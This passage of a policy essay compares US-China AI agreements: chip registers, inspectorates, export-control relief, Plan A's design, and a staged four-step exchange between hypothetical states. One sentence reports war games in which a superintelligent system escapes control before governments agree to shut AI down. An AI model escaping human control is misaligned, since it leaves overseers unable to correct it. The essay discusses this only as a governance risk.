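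Members could still impose sanctions on one another. MIRI describes measures against any state that credibly moves towards superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. These escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and the seizure or disabling of hardware. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards.

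The United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council. The council would be unlikely to punish either country unless the voting rules excluded the accused country, so enforcement between them would depend mostly on what each could do alone.

### Plan A: find the chips, then set the limits

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises the order of its steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. In the early 2030s they start to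 raise a common limit on AI capabilities, at the same time and by the same amount.

The group expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found and accepts that the rest will stay hidden. If, for example, a country had 2 million H100-equivalents and hid 1.5% of them, those 30,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days, which would break a fixed threshold. Plan A tolerates this because the audited projects would have about 65 times as much computing power. The group calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

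Plan A therefore needs less complete verification than MIRI's treaty, but 98.5% is still ambitious. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips, about 5% of the world's total, to remain untraced. The figures may not be comparable, since a treaty would give inspectors records that outside researchers lack.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, explained the bargain in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, almost as it happens. He prefers this to monthly audits because a company could do a lot between two audits. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 29 days, so it would just fit between them. The monitoring equipment would initially cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price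 of each new data centre.

Plan A sets a clear order for verification but almost none for sanctions relief. Kokotajlo said that his team had no strong opinion about "the concessions, the carrots, and the sticks". The plan's largest concession to China is publishing American research methods, which would let Chinese companies catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would find this concession unacceptable, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%.

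### Who decides before anyone destroys a data centre?

Plan A would give each side a new unilateral measure rather than require it to renounce such measures. New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. The two governments could also build new data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of war. If the agreement collapsed, each could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing. Because both would have this power, whichever side used it first would expect to lose its own data centres.

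*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published soon afterwards, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of this. It quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi gives way. The critique adds that experts may disagree about whether a training method is dangerous, whereas radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles.

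One scenario author replied that the group would welcome a better structure, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than none. That may be true, but a government would probably want to know who settles disputes before it let a rival disable its data centres. The Iran agreement at least named a body to do this and set a 30-day deadline. Smaller penalties would also help, such as pausing chip deliveries while an agreed panel examined a complaint.

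Other critics fear what governments would do with such powers at home. According to the critique, Plan A would reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services guaranteed to keep no record of users' queries, and allow 100 billion without that guarantee. An author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the broader charge that tracking chips amounts to an "Orwellian dystopia". Officials can keep a register of chips without reading anyone's conversations, so governments could start with the register and debate other measures later.

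The table groups the proposals by order.

| Order | Proposal | What has to exist first | What happens to export controls | Who may punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity first | Trager and colleagues, 2023 | A certified national regulator | Members may use them against uncertified countries | Certified countries, through trade |
| Capacity first | Belfield, 2024 | Domestic rules that pass inspection | Eased for states that pass | Chip exporters, by stopping sales |
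| Capacity first, among allies | O'Keefe, 2024 | Regulation in the member states | Available against non-members | Members acting together |
| Audits before limits | Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Safety institutes with power to pause developers | Not part of the main exchange | The network of institutes |
| Phased commitments | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Located chips and monitored buildings | Aimed at non-members | Members, against anyone including one another |
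| Verification first, relief left open | Plan A, 2026 | Joint control of new chips, known locations of old ones | Left to negotiators | Each side, by destroying the other's new data centres |

### Are the chip controls good leverage?

Chatham House, a London research institute, doubted in 2026 that export controls are the best bargaining chip. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, proposes keeping export controls out of the AI talks, along with open-source policy and access to American models. It recommends a modest exchange of technical practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with nothing to negotiate. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it also describes as modest.

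Talks of this kind avoid the problem of order because neither side promises relief. They could begin now, while an exchange of chips for inspections might take years to negotiate. But they would not produce a compute threshold. If Washington kept the controls off the agenda, it could continue tightening them during the talks, and Beijing might well stop sending its best experts.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, distrusts any bargain with China because, it argues, China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to prevent others from enforcing China's obligations. The missile pledge of 2000 fits this description, but the audit protocol of 2022 does not. Even if the institute is right, its argument is mainly a reason not to grant relief first, since a state that receives nothing until it has done its part cannot take the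 benefits and skip its obligations.

IFP, like Belfield, sees the American lead as useful in a negotiation. Marsh is less sure in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project. He argues that a stronger American position makes China more willing to sign, because it would be worse off without a deal, but also makes the United States less willing. He reports that opinions within the group differ on whether export controls are good.

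A simple example shows when each effect wins. Suppose that an agreement is worth 100 to Corvia and Meldan together, and that equal terms give each of them 50. Without an agreement Corvia expects 45 and Meldan 25, so both accept equal terms. Then Corvia tightens its chip ban, which moves 10 from Meldan to Corvia. Meldan would now get only 15 by refusing, but Corvia would get 55 and no longer accepts 50. They could still agree on a division of 60 to 40, because together they lose 30 without a deal, exactly as before. (The numbers are illustrative.)

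The tighter ban therefore improves Corvia's terms if they are flexible, and prevents an agreement if Meldan insists on equality. Beijing might insist on equality, for the reason Friedman gives. Marsh also worries about measures that make an AI race less dangerous for the United States without harming China. If such a measure raised Corvia's expected outcome from 55 to 75, the two would lose only 10 by failing to agree, and a small dispute could end the talks.

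Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of smuggling. If Beijing does not know where its companies keep their smuggled chips, it cannot prove that it is complying even when it wants to. He would either repeal the controls or enforce them properly, though he says he has no strong opinion. He suspects that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal because it is ahead. Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side. The critique of Plan A gives some reasons for that belief, putting the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and listing the industries in which China leads, from batteries to industrial robots.

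### What can Washington trade if it means to deny?

A better Chinese inspectorate would not give Washington a reason to lift a ban meant to deny China chips, but an agreement could make the ban less useful. Washington withholds chips largely because Chinese developers could train powerful models on them. If inspectors could confirm that neither country was training such models, Washington would lose less by selling the chips.

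This argument is strongest at MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, where a Chinese company could use new chips only to train small models or run existing ones. It is weaker at 10²⁶, where the company could train much stronger systems. At either threshold, an army could use the chips to run existing models, so officials who worry about military uses would want to keep part of the ban.

Marsh suggests equipment that would restrict a data centre to running approved models and prevent it from training new ones. If it worked, Washington could sell China chips for running models and still deny it chips for training them, much as The Cairo Review proposed for inference hardware. Engineers still have to design and test this equipment, so it cannot be part of an early deal.

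Washington could offer some things sooner. It could promise to add no new restrictions for a fixed period while keeping all the existing ones. Beijing would have valued such a promise in November 2026, when the rule on remote access appeared during the truce. Washington could also promise not to penalise Chinese companies that declare smuggled chips, since it cannot get those chips back anyway. An amnesty could encourage more smuggling, so it should cover only chips that arrived before a date already past.

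### Is building capacity first too slow?

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the same milestone run from 2028 to 2033. If Meldan needs two years to build its inspectorate, it would finish in December 2028 if it began in December 2026. If it waited for two years of negotiations first, it would finish at the end of 2030, possibly after the systems it was supposed to control had appeared.

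The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and companies. Kokotajlo reports that the American and Chinese players quite often agree to shut down AI worldwide, but usually only after a superintelligent system has escaped control. War games reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, so they are weak evidence about real governments, but these illustrate why a government might not want to wait for a perfect inspectorate.

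Granting relief first would not solve this problem. Meldan would get chips sooner but would still need the same two years to hire its inspectors, and its companies could train larger models in the meantime. In an emergency, two governments could agree to switch off their largest data centres and check each other by satellite. This would require little enforcement capacity, but the economic cost would make it hard to sustain.

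A better reply to the objection is that much of the work can start before any agreement. IFP recommends that the United States build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify, fund verification research through the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and have its intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign computing. The United States could do all of this without China's consent. But China would have no reason to trust equipment that only Americans had tested, so Chinese engineers would eventually have to examine it.

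Marsh would start with a register of AI chips. He thinks the government could probably register chips in the US by using Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from companies. Intelligence agencies could find many of the chips abroad. He would also train a few thousand installers and auditors for the equipment that restricts data centres to approved models. His first agreement with China would require only mutual transparency and checks on large data centres, with no limits. He warns that delay makes verification harder, partly because China is building its own chip supply chain.

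Alexander expects the verification equipment for Plan A to take one to two years, rather than the five suggested earlier for large data centres. Plan A can be faster partly because companies would publish most of what inspectors would otherwise have to keep secret. Governments that want secrecy would need the longer period.

Kokotajlo now thinks that his scenario should have begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. He suggests that frontier companies, which now use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, should devote no more than 20% to them and use the rest to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. He thinks China would gain little, because its developers learn so much from American ones that a slower American frontier would slow them too. He calls these ideas tentative.

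His rule would be easier to enforce than a compute threshold but could not replace one. A company with a million chips could still train on 200,000 of them and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. But the rule would give American inspectors practice in finding out what data centres do, and Beijing could see whether Washington was willing to restrain its own companies.

### A staged exchange in four steps

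Corvia and Meldan can use several of these ideas. Suppose that both will hold their companies to 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Meldan restricts exports of a metal that Corvia's chipmakers need. The agreement names a panel that has 30 days to decide whether each step is complete. As before, all the relief together is worth 10 to Meldan and its enforcement capacity costs 4. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

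In the six-month first step, both governments register their large data centres and exchange the lists. Meldan includes its smuggled chips, and Corvia promises not to penalise their owners. Corvia also lets Meldan's companies rent computing power in a third country. Inspectors compare the lists with satellite images and sales records and ask to see a random sample of chips. The inspectors then know where most of the chips are, but not whether either government can stop a training run. Corvia can end the rentals within hours, and its whole ban is still in place. Meldan has kept its metal restrictions and spent very little.

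Step two takes another six months. Both parliaments pass laws that let officials stop any run above the threshold, with emergency powers to cut a data centre's electricity until the inspectors are ready. Corvia's law releases the chips for steps two and three automatically when the panel approves, so that companies cannot block them by delaying a vote. Corvia delivers 25,000 chips, and Meldan suspends its metal restrictions for a year at a time. The panel checks the laws, the budgets and the location of the new chips. Corvia cannot recover those chips, but it can withhold all later ones, and Meldan can let its suspension lapse.

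During step three, which lasts a year, Meldan hires its 200 inspectors and Corvia builds a similar service. Each side accompanies the other's inspectors, watches them halt a test run and reads their records of ordinary cases. Corvia then delivers 50,000 more chips. If Meldan put all 75,000 in one building, it could complete a forbidden run in 39 days, and monthly random visits would have about a 72% chance of catching the run. Raising that chance to 90% would take 22 visits a year. The panel has now seen both inspectorates at work, though it cannot rule out a small hidden site. Corvia's remaining leverage is its control of future deliveries, while Meldan can still restrict the metal or stop admitting foreign inspectors.

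Step four comes after another year of routine enforcement. Corvia renounces its chip ban and Meldan its metal restrictions on the same day, except where the panel finds a serious breach. Corvia also begins to license 100,000 chips a year. Neither government has to go first because each can act by decree, as Washington and Beijing did in their truce. The panel has a year of enforcement records from both countries, but nobody can verify that later governments will keep these promises. Each side can still ask the panel to restore its measures, and Corvia still controls each year's licences.

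| Step | Meldan's total cost | Relief received in total | Chips delivered in total | Meldan's balance if Corvia withholds this step's relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 1 | None | −0.5 |
| Two | 2 | 3 | 25,000 | −1 |
| Three | 3.5 | 6 | 75,000 | −0.5 |
| Four | 4 | 10 | 75,000, then 100,000 a year | +2 |

Meldan never risks more than 1, compared with 4 if it had to build everything first. The minimum chance it needs that Corvia is acting in good faith falls from 0.4 to about 0.14. If Meldan loses 3 by passing the law alone, because its companies fight it, the risk in step two rises to 2.5 and the minimum chance to about 0.29. Meldan could reduce that risk by asking for more rented computing power in step one.

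The exchange lasts three years, but the threshold binds companies in both countries after the first year. If the two governments have already compiled their registers before they sign, they can save most of the first six months. If neither parliament will accept a permanent promise, the governments could stop after step three and keep renewing the suspensions. Meldan would then have gained relief worth 6 and given up 3.5, and Corvia would still have its ban in reserve.
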